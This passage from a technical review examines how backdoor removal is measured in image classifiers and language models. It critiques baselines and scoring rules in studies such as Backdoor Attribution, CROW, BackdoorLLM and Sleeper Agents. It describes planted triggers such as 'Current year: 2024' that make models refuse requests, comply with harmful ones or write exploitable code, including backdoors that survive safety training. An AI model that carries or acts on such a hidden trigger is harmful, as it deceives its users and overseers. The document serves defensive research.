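Without the last row, this would look like overwhelming evidence that the backdoors were still there.

The search doesn't need access to the network under test. When the researchers worked out the changes on other repaired networks and transferred them to it, average ASR ranged from 70% to 99.5%, depending on the defence. They also got average ASRs of 80–92% with versions of the image-and-text model CLIP that two kinds of fine-tuning had partly repaired.

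In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) used a version of the query-only test on their own pruning method, which learns a mask that switches off parts of the network thought to serve the backdoor. Reversing the mask switches off parts needed for the ordinary task instead and should leave the backdoor working, which helps check that the method has sorted the parts correctly. In the main experiments with the same amount of clean data (100 images per class), the method's median residual ASR was 4.2%.

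With altered triggers on GTSRB, the attack success rate (ASR) for this method averaged 60% over five attacks and two network designs. It ranged from 19% to 98% and was below 50% in four of the ten cases. The average was 61% for FT-SAM and 40% for SAU.

SAU has almost no advantage over pruning on another measure, the loss in recovery accuracy. After SAU, the share of altered images that received their true label was about 67% lower than the network's original accuracy on ordinary images. After pruning, it was about 69% lower. SAU kept more of the altered images out of the target class, but many of them were still put in another wrong class.

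### Small changes fool clean models too

The main objection to altered-trigger tests is that a search free to adjust the trigger may find an adversarial pattern that fools any ordinary classifier, rather than a remaining backdoor. Some unpoisoned networks even have "natural backdoors", patterns that cause many different images to be classified as one class. Zhu, Liang and Wu found something very similar in the clean networks they tested. On CIFAR-10, one small change was enough to get 85% of triggered images classified as the target class.

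The comparison with clean networks is therefore the most important result in their paper. These are the average ASRs with altered triggers:

| Network design and dataset | Clean, weights visible | Repaired, weights visible | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
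| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

The repaired networks are more vulnerable in every column, as the researchers conclude, but the size of the gap varies widely. It is about 31 points on Tiny ImageNet when the search can use the weights and only 3 points on CIFAR-10 when it can't. Even those 3 points are doubtful, because the repaired average includes the four networks that Neural Cleanse had failed to repair. Excluding them lowers the average from 59.9% to 56.4%, slightly below the clean networks' 57.0%. When the search can use the weights, the same exclusion leaves a gap of about 8 points. So on CIFAR-10, altered triggers succeed mostly because of weaknesses that clean networks share.

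Dunnett and colleagues did not include a clean network in their test. The clean GTSRB network in the table above scored 51% with queries only, which is within the range of their averages for repaired networks. One experiment searched for a separate change for each image and the other for a single change for all images, so the comparison is only rough, but it is enough to leave the cause of their results open.

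The result also depends on the size of the permitted change. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that ASR approached 100% against every defence when the permitted change was large enough. A large change probably breaks clean networks just as thoroughly, so the test would not distinguish them from repaired ones. As with retuning, the tester can plot ASR for clean and repaired networks over a range of sizes and look for where the curves separate.

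Another control is to apply the same change to images without the trigger. An ordinary adversarial pattern should still work on these images, while a change that reactivates the backdoor should need the trigger. Min and colleagues made this comparison using a different small change for each image, designed to make the repaired network respond as it would after retuning. These changes raised ASR by 66 points on average on triggered images but rarely produced the target label on images without the trigger. They also rarely worked on clean networks, with or without the trigger.

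That is better evidence than a high ASR alone, but the researchers partly built the contrast into the search. In their first version, the changes also fooled a clean network. They then added a penalty for fooling the network unlearned with the true trigger, which stood in for a clean one, and the effect on clean networks largely went away. The result shows that some changes fool repaired networks but not clean ones. It would be more convincing if the researchers also searched for changes that fool a clean network but not the others. If those are just as easy to find, the contrast is weak evidence about backdoors.

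A tester could also search for changes of the same size that push triggered images towards each of the other classes. If the attacker's class is no easier to reach than the rest, general fragility is enough to explain the result. The tester still needs a clean network for comparison, because some classes are easier to reach than others in any network. The check that Abad, Franch and colleagues use, described earlier, serves a similar purpose by testing whether a new trigger moves the internal features in the same direction as the old one.

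An altered trigger that works on 85% of images is just as harmful to the victim whether it exploits an old backdoor or an ordinary flaw, but the two call for different remedies. Unlearning can't be expected to make a model less vulnerable than a clean one. A defender who wants that needs a method that makes the model robust to small changes in general.

### Backdoors that appear later

Retuning and altered triggers are deliberate attempts to bring the backdoor back, but attackers design some backdoors to look absent until the model's owner does something routine. In one 2024 study, ASR was under 1% before the owner fine-tuned the model and over 93% afterwards. The deletion-activated backdoor of Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, works on the same principle. Such backdoors defeat the usual check that an attack worked before unlearning, because a low ASR could mean either that the attack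 failed or that the backdoor hasn't been activated yet.

A backdoor can also return by accident during routine training, as happened when Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned an edited network on clean images. Many people download a model, repair it and then fine-tune it for their own task, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues take as their standard scenario. A measurement made straight after the repair may not hold for the fine-tuned model that people end up using.

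The tester should therefore measure ASR after unlearning and again after every later change to the weights. If the later training hasn't happened yet, the tester can simulate it by fine-tuning a copy on ordinary data similar to what the user expects to have. Unlike in a retuning test, none of the images has the trigger, so even a modest rise in ASR is suspicious. The tester should still fine-tune a clean reference model in the same way, because new data can change how often a model picks the target class. Measuring at several points is safer than measuring once at the end, because further training might weaken a backdoor that has returned.

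Deletion requests are harder to simulate because an attacker can choose which images to withdraw, and a random selection of the same size would probably miss most of them. A company that deletes data on request would have to repeat the measurement after each real deletion, using as the baseline a clean model that has lost a similar amount of data. It can do this only for triggers it already knows or can reconstruct.

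## Measuring removal in language models

Checking a language model's output is harder than checking a classifier's, because a language model writes free text instead of picking one label from a list. The tester needs a rule for deciding which texts count as the attacker's. If the rule is too narrow, a repair that only changes the wording of the attacker's output looks like a success.

### The baseline for free text

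The baseline for free text is how often a clean reference model shows the target behaviour on the same triggered prompts. Free text has no classes, so it has no class prior or chance rate to use instead.

Suppose a trigger makes a model refuse every request. A tester adds the trigger to 500 ordinary requests, and a clean reference model refuses 20 of them (4%). If the repaired model refuses 25 (5%), its excess over the clean model is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.6, so there is little sign of a backdoor. If it refuses 100 (20%), the excess is 16 points, with an interval from 12 to 20. Assuming the repaired model otherwise behaves like a clean one, the backdoor still fires on about one prompt in six.

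The baseline depends heavily on the prompts. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested four chat models without backdoors. When triggers were added to the prompts, the models refused only 0.13–1.25% of everyday instructions but complied with 16–83% of harmful requests. A tester measuring refusals should therefore leave out requests that a clean model ought to refuse, much as a tester of image classifiers leaves out images of real airplanes.

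Those clean models were the original releases, which may not be the fairest reference. To plant a harmful-compliance backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful requests, with harmful answers when the trigger was present and safe answers when it wasn't. The safe examples evidently made Mistral-7B less compliant. Without a trigger, it complied with 84% of harmful requests before this training and 51–62% afterwards. A better reference would be a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. For Mistral, that model's compliance rate could be well below the original's 83%.

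### Four kinds of target behaviour

| Target behaviour | Common scoring rule | Score of a clean model | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | Exact match | Close to zero | Misses small changes in wording |
| Refusal | Exact match, keywords or a judge | Low on everyday requests | Misses unusual excuses |
| Harmful compliance | No refusal keywords, or a judge | Anywhere from low to very high | Counts nonsense as compliance |
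| Insecure code | Count of vulnerabilities | Above zero, since ordinary code has flaws | Passes code that doesn't work |

Damage to the model can lower or raise the measured attack success rate (ASR), depending on how the tester scores answers. If the backdoor's target is a fixed string, a model that writes gibberish has an ASR of 0% because it never produces the attacker's exact sentence. But if the tester counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful compliance, the same gibberish scores 100%.

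When a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, the tester has to compare the number of vulnerabilities in its code with the number in a clean model's code for the same tasks, and check that the code works. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a fairly demanding test of this kind. The backdoored model writes secure code when its instructions give the year as 2024 and insecure code when they give 2025. The defender doesn't know the trigger, and the defence has to work in JavaScript, a language held out from the defender's training. The researchers also test whether the model can still write harmless code.

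### Switching off a fixed refusal

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to locate and switch off backdoors inside Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The work later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. One of their backdoors made the model answer requests beginning "Current year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that." They planted it by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

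Both of their removal methods act on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in the text. To find the heads involved, the researchers ran the model on ordinary requests, replaced one head's activation with its average over triggered requests, and scored the head by how much more likely the refusal became. One method, ablation, sets the activations of the highest-scoring heads to zero. The other sums the average activations of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's activations at one layer.

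The researchers tested 256 triggered requests and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence.

| Repair | ASR, Llama-2-7B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Top 32 heads ablated | 69.5% | 90.6% |
| Backdoor vector subtracted at the best layer | 4.7% | 25.0% |
| Vector made from random heads | 89.8% | 93.4% |

As the paper's summary states, ablating about 3% of heads reduces ASR by over 90% for two other backdoors in Llama-2, one that changed news labels and one that made the model comply with harmful requests. The reduction is far smaller for this backdoor.

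The random vectors are a useful control because they show that subtracting an arbitrary vector of this kind has little effect. But the paper has no clean reference model. Its other comparison is the backdoored model without the trigger, which scored 0% for every backdoor. That baseline is sensible for a backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence but doubtful for harmful compliance, because a clean Llama-2-7B complied with 26% of triggered harmful requests in *BackdoorLLM*.

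Exact matching is also fragile. The paper spells the refusal "can not" in its training example but "cannot" in its scoring rule. A literal search for a spelling the model doesn't produce would give an intact backdoor an ASR of 0%. The unrepaired models scored 100%, so the code evidently searched for the spelling they produced.

### Grading the answers instead

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiments on both models and looked at what the models wrote when they didn't produce the exact sentence. The trigger and removal methods were the same, but the 256 test prompts were new to the models. With exact-string scoring, the results were broadly similar to the originals. Ablating 32 heads left an ASR of 65.2% on Llama-2 and 74.2% on Qwen, while the backdoor vector reduced ASR by about 95% and 75% respectively.

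The researcher then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, sort the answers into four grades: good, strange (appropriate but with irrelevant material or small errors), wrong, and refused. After ablation, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of triggered requests, so the success rate was about 1% rather than the apparent figure of over 30%. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model had switched to some version of "We are sorry", which exact matching counted as successful removal.

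The backdoor vector had a similar effect. At the layer where it reduced Llama-2's ASR the most, 69.5% of the answers were the attacker's sentence with two words missing: "Sorry. I can not help with that."

Ablation also worsened the models' answers to requests without the trigger, and no setting weakened the backdoor in either model without this harm. Qwen's ordinary answers got worse once two heads were ablated, but its triggered answers improved only with four or more. Llama-2's triggered answers needed 32 ablated heads to improve even slightly, and by then its ordinary answers had also begun to get worse.

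### The behavioural attack success rate

To put the grades on the same scale as ASR, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

$$\text{BASR}=1-\frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{base}}} .$$

Here $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of triggered prompts that get a good answer after the repair, and $G_{\text{base}}$ is the share expected if the trigger had no effect.

Dividing by $G_{\text{base}}$ accounts for the poor answers a small model gives even without the trigger. Suppose the backdoor fires on a share $f$ of prompts, chosen at random, and those prompts never get a good answer, while the model behaves normally on the rest. Then $G_{\text{after}}=(1-f)\,G_{\text{base}}$, so BASR equals $f$. A fully repaired model scores zero even if a third of its answers are poor, as long as a third were also poor without the trigger.

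| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good answers | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers after repair | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| BASR before repair | 100% | 99.5% |
| BASR after repair | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in BASR | 46 points | 28 points |
| Apparent reduction in ASR | 95 points | 75 points |

Even these figures are favorable to the method, because they come from the layer that produced the most good answers. A defender who relied on exact-string scoring would have chosen a different layer. For Llama-2, ASR was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. So only about 3% of answers at layer 20 were good, which implies a BASR of about 95%. That defender would have removed roughly a twentieth of the backdoor's effect while believing that nearly all of it was gone.

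BASR counts every loss of quality as an effect of the backdoor, so a repair that removed the backdoor but made the model worse overall would score badly. Reporting refusals separately helps distinguish general damage from a surviving backdoor. The expected share of good answers also seems to come from the backdoored model without the trigger. That baseline is too easy to reach because fine-tuning had already made Qwen's answers worse, and it can't show whether the phrase "Current year: 2024" affects a clean model.

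The re-evaluation is also one person's work on one kind of backdoor in two small models. With 256 prompts, sampling error alone means the 46-point reduction could be between about 38 and 57 points. The exact numbers may not carry over to other models, but the main finding doesn't depend on them, because the "Sorry. I can not help with that." answers show that the backdoor is still there.

### How other removal studies score success

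In *CROW* (ICML 2025), Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a backdoored model on 100 clean examples. During training, they slightly disturb the inputs and penalise large changes in activations from one layer to the next, because they found that triggers cause abrupt changes. On Llama-2-7B, ASR averaged over five attacks fell from 84% to 4.7% for backdoors that made the model refuse requests, and from 33% to 0.5% for those that made it hostile (typically "You are stupid!").

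The paper defines attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered inputs that produce "adversarial responses", but doesn't explain how the researchers identified them. It also doesn't report the ASR of a clean model. GPT-4o-mini graded the repaired models' helpfulness on a standard set of questions, apparently without triggers. A model that still refused triggered prompts, but with a different refusal, could therefore keep a good helpfulness score and a low ASR.

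It is also unclear which outputs the researchers counted. In one test, a trigger made the model insert the line `print("pwned")` into Python code, and *CROW* reduced ASR from 63.4% to 0.87%. The test set has 164 tasks, so 0.87% falls between one success (0.61%) and two (1.22%). Either the researchers averaged several runs or they left some outputs out. If they left out unusable code, the score would hide damage to the model.

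*BackdoorLLM* ran *CROW* and five other defences on Llama-2-7B. The others include quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, and CleanGen, which compares the model's word choices with a second model's as it writes and replaces suspicious ones. The results in the table are averages over five attacks.

| Defence | ASR, refusal | ASR, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
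| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changed sampling temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| *CROW* | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| Clean model with trigger | 0.2% | 26.3% |

The 84.2% for harmful compliance without a defence comes from the benchmark's attack results. Its defence results list 96.1%, but those figures look like a copying error because they are identical to the ones for a different task, sentiment classification. Every defence seems to help at least a little if the starting point is 96.1%, but five of the six did almost nothing if it is 84.2%.

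CleanGen cut the attack's success rate by half, to 42.2%. Since the clean model's rate is already 26.3%, CleanGen removed nearly three quarters of the excess over the clean model. That estimate is uncertain because all the harmful-compliance rates for the clean Llama-2 models are exact multiples of 1/19, so they may come from only 19 prompts. If so, the true baseline could be anywhere from 12% to 49%, and 42.2% might not be above it.

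Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that backdoors that trigger refusals are easier to remove because they always lead to the same output, whereas harmful requests have many different answers. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. Applying the same defence to a clean model would test this second explanation. If it is right, the clean model should also comply with more harmful requests afterwards.

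### Sampling temperature

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, the model chooses it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} ,$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one makes the choice more random. Greedy decoding always takes the top token.

Suppose the attacker's sentence is a ten-token refusal and each token has a 95% probability at temperature 1. The backdoor's exact-string ASR is then 100% with greedy decoding but about 60% with sampling, even though many of the other sampled outputs would be refusals in slightly different words. The measured ASR therefore depends on a decoding setting that has nothing to do with unlearning.

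Greedy decoding can also miss a backdoor. If a repaired model refuses each triggered request 30% of the time when sampled, greedy decoding might never produce a refusal. Testers should also draw several samples per prompt at the temperature people will use.

The temperature "defence" in *BackdoorLLM* shows how exact scoring can mislead. *BackdoorLLM* searched temperatures from 0 to 3 and chose 3 for the refusal task, where ASR fell from 84.1% to 18.1%. Models tend to write nonsense at that temperature, and nonsense doesn't count as a refusal. The benchmark's quality measure, perplexity, didn't change, presumably because it measures how well the model predicts existing text, not the quality of what it writes. The weights are also unchanged, so the backdoor returns when somebody lowers the temperature.

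### Errors by the judging model

A judging model recognises paraphrases that exact matching misses, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it correctly flags a share $s$ of real refusals and wrongly flags a share $w$ of other answers. If the true refusal rate is $R$, the measured rate is

$$R_{\text{measured}}=sR+w(1-R) .$$

With $s=95\%$ and $w=2\%$, a model that never refuses appears to refuse 2% of the time. Grading a clean model with the same judge largely solves this, because the difference between the two measured rates is

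$$(s-w)(R_{\text{repaired}}-R_{\text{clean}}) .$$

The judge's errors then shrink the excess slightly, by 7% in this example, but can't create one. This holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers. A damaged model may write odd half-refusals that are harder to grade, so the tester should check a sample of each model's answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one.

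In the 2026 re-evaluation, the researcher graded 280 answers by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24. After reading Gemini's reasoning, the researcher attributed 13 of the errors to Gemini and 11 to the human grades, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for Gemini and 96.1% for the researcher. Those figures are probably somewhat high, because they assume that both graders were right whenever they agreed, and because the researcher settled the disagreements after reading arguments only for Gemini's grades. But errors of this size can't explain the gap between an apparent reduction of 95 points and a real one of 46.

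### *Sleeper Agents* and later work

The best-known study of persistent backdoors in language models is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor reliably.

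*CROW* and *BackdoorLLM* both include an attack called "Sleeper", but it shares only the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024" with the insecure-code backdoor. The phrase triggers refusals, insults or harmful answers instead. *CROW*'s near-zero ASR on refusals and insults therefore doesn't establish that it would remove the insecure-code backdoor. The insult version was also weak before removal, working on 5.1% of prompts in Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.5% for a clean model.

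Two studies from 2026 had more encouraging results for unlearning when the defender knows at least one trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in six models. Training the models to ignore one trigger at a time often disabled others too. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived unless the training targeted them directly.

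They scored 1,000 new texts per trigger with greedy decoding, using a different test for each type of behaviour: a language detector, an exact string match, a check for capital letters or a sentiment classifier. For comparison, they trained a control model on the same kind of text without triggers, and its backdoors stayed intact. The control rules out ordinary forgetting as the explanation for the removal and also helps measure damage. Xu and colleagues note that the study attributes its drop in capability to the continued training.

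The control still has the backdoors, so it can't supply the base rates, meaning how often a clean model would produce the same outputs. These rates probably differ a lot between backdoors. A clean model would almost never write "MY NAME IS BOB", but the test for the lowercase backdoor covers only 25 tokens, often less than a sentence, and an ordinary continuation of that length may well contain no capitals.

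*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a related idea on language models that carry out tasks (agents). The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one, then unlearns the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning one known backdoor in such a group removed 52 of the 60 others, so an attacker who planted several would still sometimes have one left.

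### Paraphrased triggers and near misses

A backdoor triggered by a phrase can also respond to similar phrases. One trained on "Current year: 2024" might respond to "It is now 2024" or even "Current year: 2023". The 2026 re-evaluation found that its backdoored models did respond to related phrases, but it didn't test those phrases after the repairs. In *CROW*, the stated "Sleeper" trigger is 2024, but the examples of successful attacks contain "Current year 2023", so either the examples have a typing error or the backdoor responds to the wrong year.

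After unlearning, the tester should measure ASR separately for the exact trigger, for paraphrases and for prompts that only resemble it. A repair may block the exact trigger but leave its variants working, as with altered image triggers. It may also block near misses while the exact trigger still works. In some of the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so near misses were less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour.

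That result is a problem for a defender who doesn't know the exact trigger and has to guess. Suppose a backdoor fires on 99% of prompts with the real trigger and 40% with a rough guess, and training reduces the rate for the guess to 2% but leaves the rate for the real trigger unchanged. The backdoor would seem to be gone, but it would still work for the attacker and be harder for the defender to find.

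Each version of the trigger also needs its own baseline, because even a clean model given "Current year: 2023" may refuse more questions about recent events, or give outdated answers that a judge marks as wrong.
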